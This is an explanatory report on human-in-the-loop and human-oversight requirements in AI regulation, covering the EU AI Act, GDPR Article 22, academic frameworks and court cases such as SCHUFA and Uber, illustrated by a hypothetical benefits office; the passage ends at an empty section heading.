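# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements in AI Regulation

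## Where the requirement for a human in the loop comes from

A human-in-the-loop requirement obliges an organisation to involve a person in decisions that a computer system could otherwise make alone. In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, but lawmakers often use the phrase more loosely. For its study of American law, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term broadly as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The paper cites a count by the scholar Ben Green of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some kind of human involvement or oversight. It notes that some of these policies actually put a human *on* the loop, where the process runs by itself and a person can stop or change it. The European Union went further in 2024 and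 wrote human oversight (assigned monitoring of an AI system, with the ability to intervene) into a general statute on AI, the AI Act.

### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day. A model scores each one for eligibility, and 5% of its scores are wrong. Three caseworkers have seven hours each to review the scores.

If the office paid or refused every claim on the score alone, each outcome would be an automated decision, which a system produces from data about a person with no human contribution. The company that developed the model and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office is the deployer because it uses the model under its own authority. The caseworkers are the overseers because the office has assigned them to monitor the system and intervene. The applicant is the affected person and may not know that a model scored the claim.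 The European Commission's *AI Act* page says AI needs rules partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. One of its examples is an application for a public benefit. The page also lists certain uses of AI that control access to essential public services as high-risk, the category on which the Act places its strictest duties.

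Three people working seven hours have 1,260 minutes between them, or about 76 seconds per application if nobody takes a break. Around 50 of the day's outputs are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 950. Spending 76 seconds on each application could satisfy a rule that requires only that "a human reviews every decision", but it might not leave the applicant any better off. The history of the requirement helps explain why an office can so easily comply without helping applicants.

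### Control rooms, cockpits and data protection

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. An open-loop controller, such as a toaster on a timer, acts without measuring the result. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, uses a sensor's measurements of the output to correct it. A worker who watches a dial and turns a valve is literally in the loop, since no correction happens without them. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan on how automation moved from open-loop machinery through simple closed-loop control to systems that recognise patterns and learn. As this happened, the human's work often shifted from making the correction to watching a machine make it.

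This turned out to be a difficult job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers who tried to improve an operator's life through automation could make it worse. Five years later the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner carrying 290 civilians. In Jones's account, an automated radar system designed to detect Soviet bombers had initially identified the plane as an enemy, and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. The US Navy's own inquiry put more weight on the crew's misreading of correct data. In both accounts, humans were in the loop and did not prevent the error. Jones contrasts this with an online chess tournament in 2005, in which two amateurs with computers beat the supercomputer Hydra and several teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker at chess than the grandmasters but much better at working with their machines.

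Aviation also supplied a theory of how to divide work between humans and machines. In 1951 a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts, studying air traffic control, listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use the abbreviation of these phrases to name the "MABA-MABA trap". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, assuming that the strengths of the two will simply add up. Crootof and colleagues object that a human and a machine working together create problems of their own, which need their own rules.

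European data protection law developed a requirement for human involvement separately. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, the act only barred using such processing as the *sole* basis. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended this weaker rule across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The directive made exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by a law with safeguards. A revised version of the right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation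 (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

An organisation can escape a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions by adding a person to the process. Neither the French act nor the Directive specified how much that person had to do.

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) explores the role of dignity in this branch of data protection law. Protecting dignity is a different reason for wanting a human than the engineer's, which is to catch errors. An engineer who adds a caseworker to catch some of the 50 errors should be willing to remove the caseworker if tests show that the errors get through anyway. Someone who thinks an applicant is owed a human judgement would want the caseworker even if the model were never wrong, and should be dissatisfied with 76 seconds, however accurate the result. If a rule doesn't state its reason, the office can't tell which of these aims it has to achieve.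 Jones's 2015 article includes the European right among five cases in which the law inserted or removed a human to protect some value and, Jones argues, undermined that value or the law's own goal.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's policy papers on AI drew on both reasons. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea through these papers. The Commission's 2018 AI strategy did not use the term "human oversight", but it already called for people to be able to retrace the steps behind a system's decision. In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the Commission, gave a fuller account in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight.

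The group included people's self-determination under "agency", meaning that an AI system should help its users make better-informed choices and should not manipulate or deceive them. Oversight was one of several safeguards, and the group wanted its intensity to depend on the application and the risk. For example, Griesel and Matschak write that intensive testing might make up for a lack of human supervision. By that reasoning, if the benefits office admits that three caseworkers cannot check 1,000 files properly, the model should be tested much more heavily before anyone uses it.

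In a White Paper of 2020 the Commission adopted the group's guidelines and became more concrete. It described four forms that oversight might take:

- An output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it.
- An output takes effect at once, and a human can review and revise it afterwards.
- A human monitors the system while it runs and can intervene in real time or switch it off.
- The designers build in limits, and the system hands the decision to a human when it reaches them.

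The White Paper's example of prior validation was that only a human should reject an application for social security benefits, which is almost exactly the case of the benefits office. A year later, in a review of its plans for AI, the Commission was similarly firm about law enforcement, migration and asylum, where AI was to assist but never make decisions on its own.

All of this was soft law: official statements of intent that no court would enforce. The Commission began to change that in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act. Article 14 of the proposal required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use, and the article was still in the Act when it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the drafts, noted that organisations buy these systems to save money through autonomous decisions, and that it is unclear how requiring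 human oversight fits with that purpose. The final text did not resolve this tension. The benefits office, for example, presumably acquired its model because it could not afford to have people read 1,000 files a day.

### Statutes, guidance and standards

How precise a requirement is depends a good deal on the kind of text that contains it.

A statute is legally binding, and breaking it can lead to fines. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas the 1995 Directive set goals that each state had to write into its own law. Legislators tend to use general words because a single article has to cover a hiring tool, a border checkpoint and a benefits office. Article 14, for example, uses the word "effectively" without setting figures for time, caseload or errors caught.

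Official guidance explains how an authority interprets the statute and can include worked examples. An office that ignores it takes a risk, but the guidance does not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has final authority over the interpretation of EU law. The expert group's 2019 guidelines had even less weight because there was no AI statute to interpret.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Providers therefore have a strong incentive to do what the standard specifies, and possibly not much more.

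The statute does not establish whether 76 seconds per file is enough. Guidance might include an example of a comparable office whose caseload is too high. A standard could in principle prescribe a trial with real reviewers and planted errors, and a provider whose system passed would be presumed to comply. But that presumption would mainly cover the system as the provider built it, while the 76 seconds result from how the office staffs the work.

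### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. For systems that count as high-risk because of their use, including the benefits office's model, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

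A public body may have longer than that. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. So if the provider lawfully puts the first copy into service in November 2027, the office could install another in 2029 and run it until August 2030 without the oversight that the Act requires, provided that the design doesn't change significantly.

 

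The Digital Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged, as well as Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. It softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. This matters most for the caseworkers in the years before Article 26 applies to their office, because until then Article 4 is the Act's main provision on preparing them. An office that offered them an optional online course could probably argue that it had complied.

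The amendments also require the Commission's guidelines on the high-risk rules to cover Article 26, so deployers should eventually get official advice on their own duties. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where other EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Neither product provision applies to the benefits office.

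### The political demand in late 2026

Political interest in human control continued despite the postponement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and advise against compromising existing legislation. They accept that lower-risk applications may move faster, but want more testing, human oversight and safeguards where a use of AI carries high risks, runs largely on its own or is hard to undo. A wrongly refused benefit can formally be reversed, but an applicant who has gone two months without income may not consider the harm reversible.

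Two weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which Burnham wants international agreement, as a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This would also describe the caseworkers' oversight, but Burnham was discussing how AI itself is developed. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the exchange, in which Byrne, a member of parliament, asked about companies starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham quoted a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported evidence that AI is already speeding up the development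 of new models and called it highly uncertain how far this will go. The humans in this case are the researchers who build the models, and a rule written for caseworkers and benefit claims would not cover them.

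## The positions a human can hold in an automated process, and what each is for

The terms most widely used in Europe come from the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines*, in which the Commission's expert group named three positions. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision a system makes. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it. In the benefits office, these might be a caseworker who handles each claim, a caseworker who monitors the claims as they are processed, and the head of the office, who acquired the model and can get rid of it.

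The definitions change as people repeat them. The online guide *Human Agency and Oversight* keeps the group's reference to every decision, but the law firm Pinsent Masons paraphrases the same position as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which would include design and training and might never involve a caseworker. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines meanings from three fields. In aviation the human in the loop prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning the human's responses are used for further training.

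Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the process is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the process is moving the lift between floors, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, nobody at the benefits office is in the loop when a claim is scored, but the caseworkers may be when it is decided.

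### Levels of automation

Engineers have long preferred to describe these positions on a scale rather than by name. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The scale for choosing and acting has ten levels, from level 1, where the machine offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. For example, the benefits office could fully automate the collection of wage records and still leave the decision near the bottom of the scale.

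Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this scale treats the most important break as just another step. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Suppose all three caseworkers are ill. At level 5, 1,000 claims wait and nobody is paid. At level 6, the model's 1,000 decisions take effect, including the 50 or so that are wrong.

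### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux build their definitions on this difference. They call the role of a person in the loop constitutive and compare it to a gate, since no decision takes effect without that person. The role of a person on the loop is corrective, like a switch, because the process produces decisions unless someone outside it intervenes. Instead of correcting the decision itself, an overseer might adjust the model, redesign the screen on which caseworkers read the scores, or change the office's procedures.

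They divide the corrective role by when the person acts:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews past decisions and corrects how the system behaves in future.
- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system runs, then revises them in the light of the results.

Oversight is synchronous when the overseer can stop a decision before it goes out, however long the decision is held. For example, if the office holds the day's decisions until six o'clock and then sends them unless a supervisor stops them, the supervisor is a synchronous overseer.

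*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous oversight in a university course. Over three months, eight tutors reviewed chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor read a bad answer, the student had already received it, so the feedback could only help later students. Even that was limited, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and it went into the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had improved the interface.

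This distinction could determine whether a benefits applicant can pay the rent. A supervisor who studies last month's refusals may improve the model for the next applicants but does not, in that role, get benefits to anyone already refused. The White Paper's option of revising an output after it has taken effect fits awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme, where asynchronous review acts on the process and not on the individual decision. Reopening a claim is probably best treated as a separate process in which the caseworker is a gate.

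An anticipatory overseer might rule that the model must pass any claim from a household with children to a caseworker. Baum and Laux add conditions to distinguish this oversight from ordinary design, which also constrains what a system later does. The rule must apply to a live process in a specific place of use, and the person must be able to inspect the results and change the rule. They expect this mode to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast for anyone to correct each decision.

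Two people in the same position can relate to the system in very different ways, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate dimension. A judge who reads a computer's estimate of reoffending risk can weigh it against other knowledge of the case, and could in principle have formed the same judgement without it. They call this relationship complementary. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not have formed the same judgement without the display, and they call that relationship hybrid. Their most worrying example is an intensive care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come from the warning system itself. The doctor can override any alert, but decides whether to do so partly from a sense of risk learned from the system. A caseworker who has spent two years looking at the score before opening the file may be in a similar position,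 which an organisation chart would not show.

### The human as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute in principle. An oracle machine is a computer that follows a fixed program but can pause at certain points to send a question to an "oracle", then continue with the answer. The definition does not specify how the oracle arrives at its answers.

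In this version, the oracle is a person. The program *T* and the person's answers *f* together compute a function written *Tᶠ*. The developer writes *T* but has little or no influence over *f*. The person's answers need not be correct or even consistent, since someone tired in the afternoon may answer differently than they did in the morning.

Chiodo and colleagues call a question a "real query" if different answers to it leave different sets of possible outputs. Suppose a machine has to determine a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Its first question is whether *m* is even. This is not a real query, because *n* could still be any whole number whatever the answer. Its second question is whether *k* is even, which is a real query because the two answers together determine whether *n* is odd or even. Without the first question, the second would not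 have been a real query either, so it isn't possible to tell whether a question is a real query by looking at that question alone.

The person can also respond to any question with an emergency stop, which ends the process without an output. Stopping does not count as a different output, so it does not make a query real. With this rule, Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
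- **Endpoint action:** the machine makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

The main example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner produces one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the driver is travelling, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and calculates between questions. The planner cannot ask everything at the start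 because later questions depend on earlier answers. It might suggest the train, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

The boundary between these arrangements is not firm. Suppose the planner asks a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions and then produces a route. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, so the planner could work out the route for each set in advance and show the driver the whole list. Choosing once from that list gives the same result as answering the 20 questions, so in theory the dialogue is very close to an endpoint action. In practice, a driver can answer 20 questions in a couple of minutes, while reading the list at one route per second would take twelve days nonstop. Chiodo and colleagues accept that people "do not operate like abstract oracles". Whether people use the influence they have in principle depends largely on the form of the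 question.

They recommend involved interaction where possible. With the same person, it can solve more problems than the other arrangements, and each question gives some insight into what the machine is doing at that point. They acknowledge that it also makes it harder to work out whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Involved interaction takes time, too. If the benefits model sent caseworkers five questions about each claim, they would have about 15 seconds for each answer.

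Showing that a person has real influence requires analysing the whole program. Counting the questions the machine asks would not prove much to an inspector, because, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, a developer could have it ask "What is 1+1?", or ask for a genuine judgement and then ignore the answer.

### Where the two accounts part

The two accounts differ most clearly on approval buttons. For Baum and Laux, a caseworker with an approval button is in the loop because no decision takes effect until the caseworker presses it. For Chiodo and colleagues, the classification depends on what the caseworker can do instead of approving. If the caseworker can only halt the claim without a result, the set-up is trivial monitoring, which they equate with being *on* the loop. If the caseworker can turn a refusal into a payment, it is an endpoint action.

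Their classification also counts a timed veto that can only halt a claim as trivial monitoring, so it cannot distinguish level 5 from level 6, although the difference is 1,000 unreviewed decisions on the day when everyone is ill. Baum and Laux's classification puts a caseworker who can only approve or halt a claim in the same category as one who can decide it either way. It would help an office to ask both what a person can change by acting and what happens if nobody acts.

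Many systems include a mandatory sign-off that has become routine. Baum and Laux still classify the person signing off as a gate, but say that a gate that always opens provides no oversight. They do see value in an attentive overseer who has the power to intervene and decides not to, because that person would have stopped a bad decision.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that a person who simply follows the machine has slipped back from endpoint action to trivial monitoring. If the caseworkers pay every claim above a certain score and refuse every claim below it, a line of code could replace them. This is a sensible description of the problem, but it fits poorly with Chiodo and colleagues' own formal definition, in which a query is real if different answers *could* lead to different outputs. The caseworkers could still decide a claim against its score, and the definition does not measure whether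 they ever do.

Emergency braking is a problem for any account based on intervention in the moment. A driver who must confirm a lane change before the car makes it is a gate for that decision, and one who can override the car's choice of route is a switch. But in an emergency the car brakes before anyone could react, so Baum and Laux conclude that the driver is not meaningfully a synchronous overseer of the braking. Someone who can adjust the braking's sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a legal range, is an anticipatory overseer. Chiodo and colleagues' formalism has no obvious place for this person, since it treats the program as given and describes the questions that arise while the program runs.

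The driver in this example holds several positions at once, and so might a caseworker. Baum and Laux allow one person to be both a gate in the process and its overseer, but they see a conflict between the roles. A caseworker who has agreed with the model 300 times today would have to admit to 300 doubtful decisions to report that the model has gone wrong. They suggest giving the job of reviewing overall patterns to someone else or, where that is impractical, designing the system to show when the caseworker's judgements differ from an independent benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the conflict. The conflict is hard even to express in the oracle account, because *f* stands for all the human answers together, regardless of who gives them or in what role.

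### Which position Article 14 requires

The two papers also read the AI Act differently. Chiodo and colleagues treat Article 14 as a simplistic human-in-the-loop rule. They think the word "effectively" suggests that trivial monitoring is not enough, but that the law does not specify what would be enough. They want regulators to name the possible arrangements and encourage involved interaction.

Baum and Laux argue that the article describes a role *on* the loop. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An overseer stands outside the chain that produces decisions and need not take part in every one. Having to click "approve" on each claim does not by itself make someone an overseer, and an attentive person with a working switch may protect applicants better.

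A provider who followed Chiodo and colleagues would build a model that takes input from caseworkers at several points in each claim. One who followed Baum and Laux would focus on alarms, error statistics and a way to override the model, and would expect the office to train someone to use them.

The wording of Article 14 favours Baum and Laux in this argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the abilities the Act expects of overseers, which include spotting anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and intervening in, overriding or disregarding outputs. These are mostly things a person does to a process that would otherwise continue. However, Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, and their conclusion partly follows from how they define an overseer. The wording also partly fits a caseworker who decides every claim, since that person can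 disregard a score too.

Part of the dispute is only about words. Chiodo and colleagues count uninvited interventions as answers to a query, so an overseer who steps in and changes a decision is in the loop by their definition. Baum and Laux agree that the overseer becomes necessary to the outcome on that occasion. The remaining disagreement is about design. Chiodo and colleagues expect frequent involvement to help people notice problems, while Baum and Laux worry that it makes people part of the process they are supposed to judge. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests these expectations on working reviewers.

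Regulators can also define oversight by its results. In a paper limited to real-time oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A gate or a switch could meet either definition, but what counts as a positive impact depends on why the office wanted a human involved.

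### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a human to play in a decision. They do not match these roles to the positions described above, but the benefits office example suggests a way to do so.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Where the benefits office would need them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Able to change a decision before it takes effect; for bias, also reviewing many decisions together |
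| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | On the loop, with a way to process claims by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more acceptable, or easier to contest | Close enough to understand the decision, with or without power to change it |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person and not as a data record | In the loop, at least for refusals |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Wherever the real power to decide lies |
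| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Anywhere visible |
| Friction | Slow the process down | In the loop |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | Anywhere on the payroll |
| Interface | Help applicants deal with the system | At the counter, possibly outside the loop |

Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MIDAS, whose errors show the case for having humans correct automated decisions. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they failed to reply, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure precisely what reviewers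 contributed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud, but the 44% error rate suggests that human review alone could still let through many false accusations.

Caseworkers at the benefits office could try to correct errors in two ways. If they check every claim for 76 seconds, each of the 50 people with a wrong result has some chance of having it corrected. If they instead review a random 100 claims, they have over 12 minutes for each and should find about five errors. They would miss the other 45 that day, but they might learn why the model goes wrong and get the provider to fix it. Detecting bias practically requires this second kind of review, because a caseworker looking at one refusal cannot see that the model refuses people from a particular district twice as often as their circumstances would justify.

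Crootof and colleagues note that a person who justifies a decision needs insight into it but not the ability to change it, which is what a person correcting errors needs most. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved in them. How the data had been collected mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision, so an office that wants applicants to accept its refusals might do better to look first at how its data is collected.

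The strong version of the argument from dignity holds that a human decision is valuable in itself, so the office needs a gate even if the caseworkers add errors. The weaker version requires only that someone take account of the applicant's situation or hear an objection. A caseworker could do that by meeting the applicant after a refusal, without having been in the loop of the original decision. An office that accepted the strong version could let the model approve claims and have caseworkers decide refusals, as in the White Paper's example. If the model recommended 200 refusals a day, the caseworkers would have a little over six minutes for each, but nobody would catch a payment made in error.

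Someone can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge", from earlier work on aviation, for a person without these who mainly absorbs the blame. A caseworker who signed each of the day's claims would absorb blame in this way, and would also satisfy anyone who wanted a stand-in.

A human in the friction role is useful because they slow the process down. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. In a benefits office, this kind of delay is attractive for refusals and demands for repayment, but less so for payments, because it keeps applicants without income waiting.

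People may cite one of these purposes when they have another in mind. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may argue that they are needed to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues warn that if everyone accepts this argument, nobody will consider requiring a more accurate system instead. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role a human is supposed to play, or at least to require the organisations that design and use these systems to state it. A regulator could apply lighter scrutiny to an organisation that defends its answer well, and fine one that refuses to answer or misdescribes the role. The benefits office would then have to state in writing whether it employs three caseworkers to find the 50 errors, to give applicants a human decision or to take responsibility for the model's mistakes.

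## When a human's part makes a decision no longer solely automated

The EU's data protection rule on automated decisions does not apply to the benefits office if its caseworkers take a real part in each decision. Otherwise, the office needs a legal ground for deciding by machine, and applicants must be able to get a human review afterwards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, distinguishes these two functions of human review. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), names them separately in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), from its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). There, "human involvement" means the part a person plays while the decision is being made, and "human intervention" means a review that the affected person can request later.

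### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, applies only under three conditions, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

- There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour.
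- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Refusing a benefit is plainly a decision with legal effects, so for the office almost everything depends on the word "solely".

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is phrased as a right, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by an EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. The benefits office has no contract with its applicants, and their consent is hardly free if they could lose their income by refusing, so the office would need a law that authorises its automated decisions.

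Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the article mentions only "suitable measures", but the Court held that these must include at least the same rights. To base a decision on sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. These conditions would almost certainly apply to a model that assesses disability benefits.

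### What a reviewer needs

Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do, so data protection authorities have tried to. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. Reviewers must check, weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and they must have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* adds that they must consider all the available input data and any additional factors.

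At the benefits office, authority would mean that a caseworker can turn a refusal into a payment without first persuading a manager. Competence would mean knowing both the benefit rules and the kinds of claim the model tends to get wrong, and considering the data would mean opening the file.

A reviewer's formal authority to override a system is of little use if the reviewer is afraid to exercise it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a March 2025 draft from the Dutch data protection authority similarly requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to exercise it when warranted.

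### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a lender in Germany refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

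If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an account of the score's logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The lender generally could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

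The Court did not examine what the bank's employees did with the score. Under its reasoning, scoring that largely determines the result stays within Article 22 even if a loan officer signs each refusal. It is less clear how strong the influence must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description to decide whether a score could be a decision at all. A score that determines the result in "almost all cases" is enough, but the judgment doesn't settle whether Article 22 covers scoring when a lender departs from the score one time in ten.

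If the provider ran the benefits model on its own servers and sent the office only scores, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA, and the provider might itself be making automated decisions. If the office runs the model, no third party is involved, so the Court's concern that applicants could lose protection when two organisations split the process applies less strongly. The Court's broad reading of "decision" could still cover the score.

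### Uber: two signatures were not enough

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case note, reports that drivers lost their accounts only after two employees of a risk team had agreed. An Amsterdam court accepted that as human intervention.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes Uber's claim that staff in Kraków had manually investigated each case. But nobody had contacted the drivers in person or heard their side, and Uber did not show that the staff's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block before deciding what to do. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

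The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same arrangement. The lower court looked at who made the final decision, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what those people had done. The benefits office might have satisfied the lower court with a list of caseworkers and a signature on each file, but probably not the appeal court.

In a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on them. WageIndicator reports that the court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Both companies had argued that revealing how they detected fraud would expose trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court found withholding the information disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained dismissals and penalties on drivers.

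In August 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart had imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found that Uber had acted without human intervention when it temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. In Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its fraud suspensions were usually brief. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. The fine concerns cases where the authority found no human involvement, so it is a less direct warning than the 2023 judgment to organisations with nominal reviewers.

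### What an applicant can find out

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union used the case to explain what "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision requires. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

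An explanation might show a benefits applicant that the model treated a three-month gap in wage records as undeclared work, and that the claim would have succeeded without the gap. The applicant can check and dispute this. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law cannot rule out access in advance for every case involving a trade secret.

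The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. On that reading, an office whose caseworkers are meaningfully involved in the decision does not owe the applicant an explanation of the model under this provision.

### The British and Californian definitions

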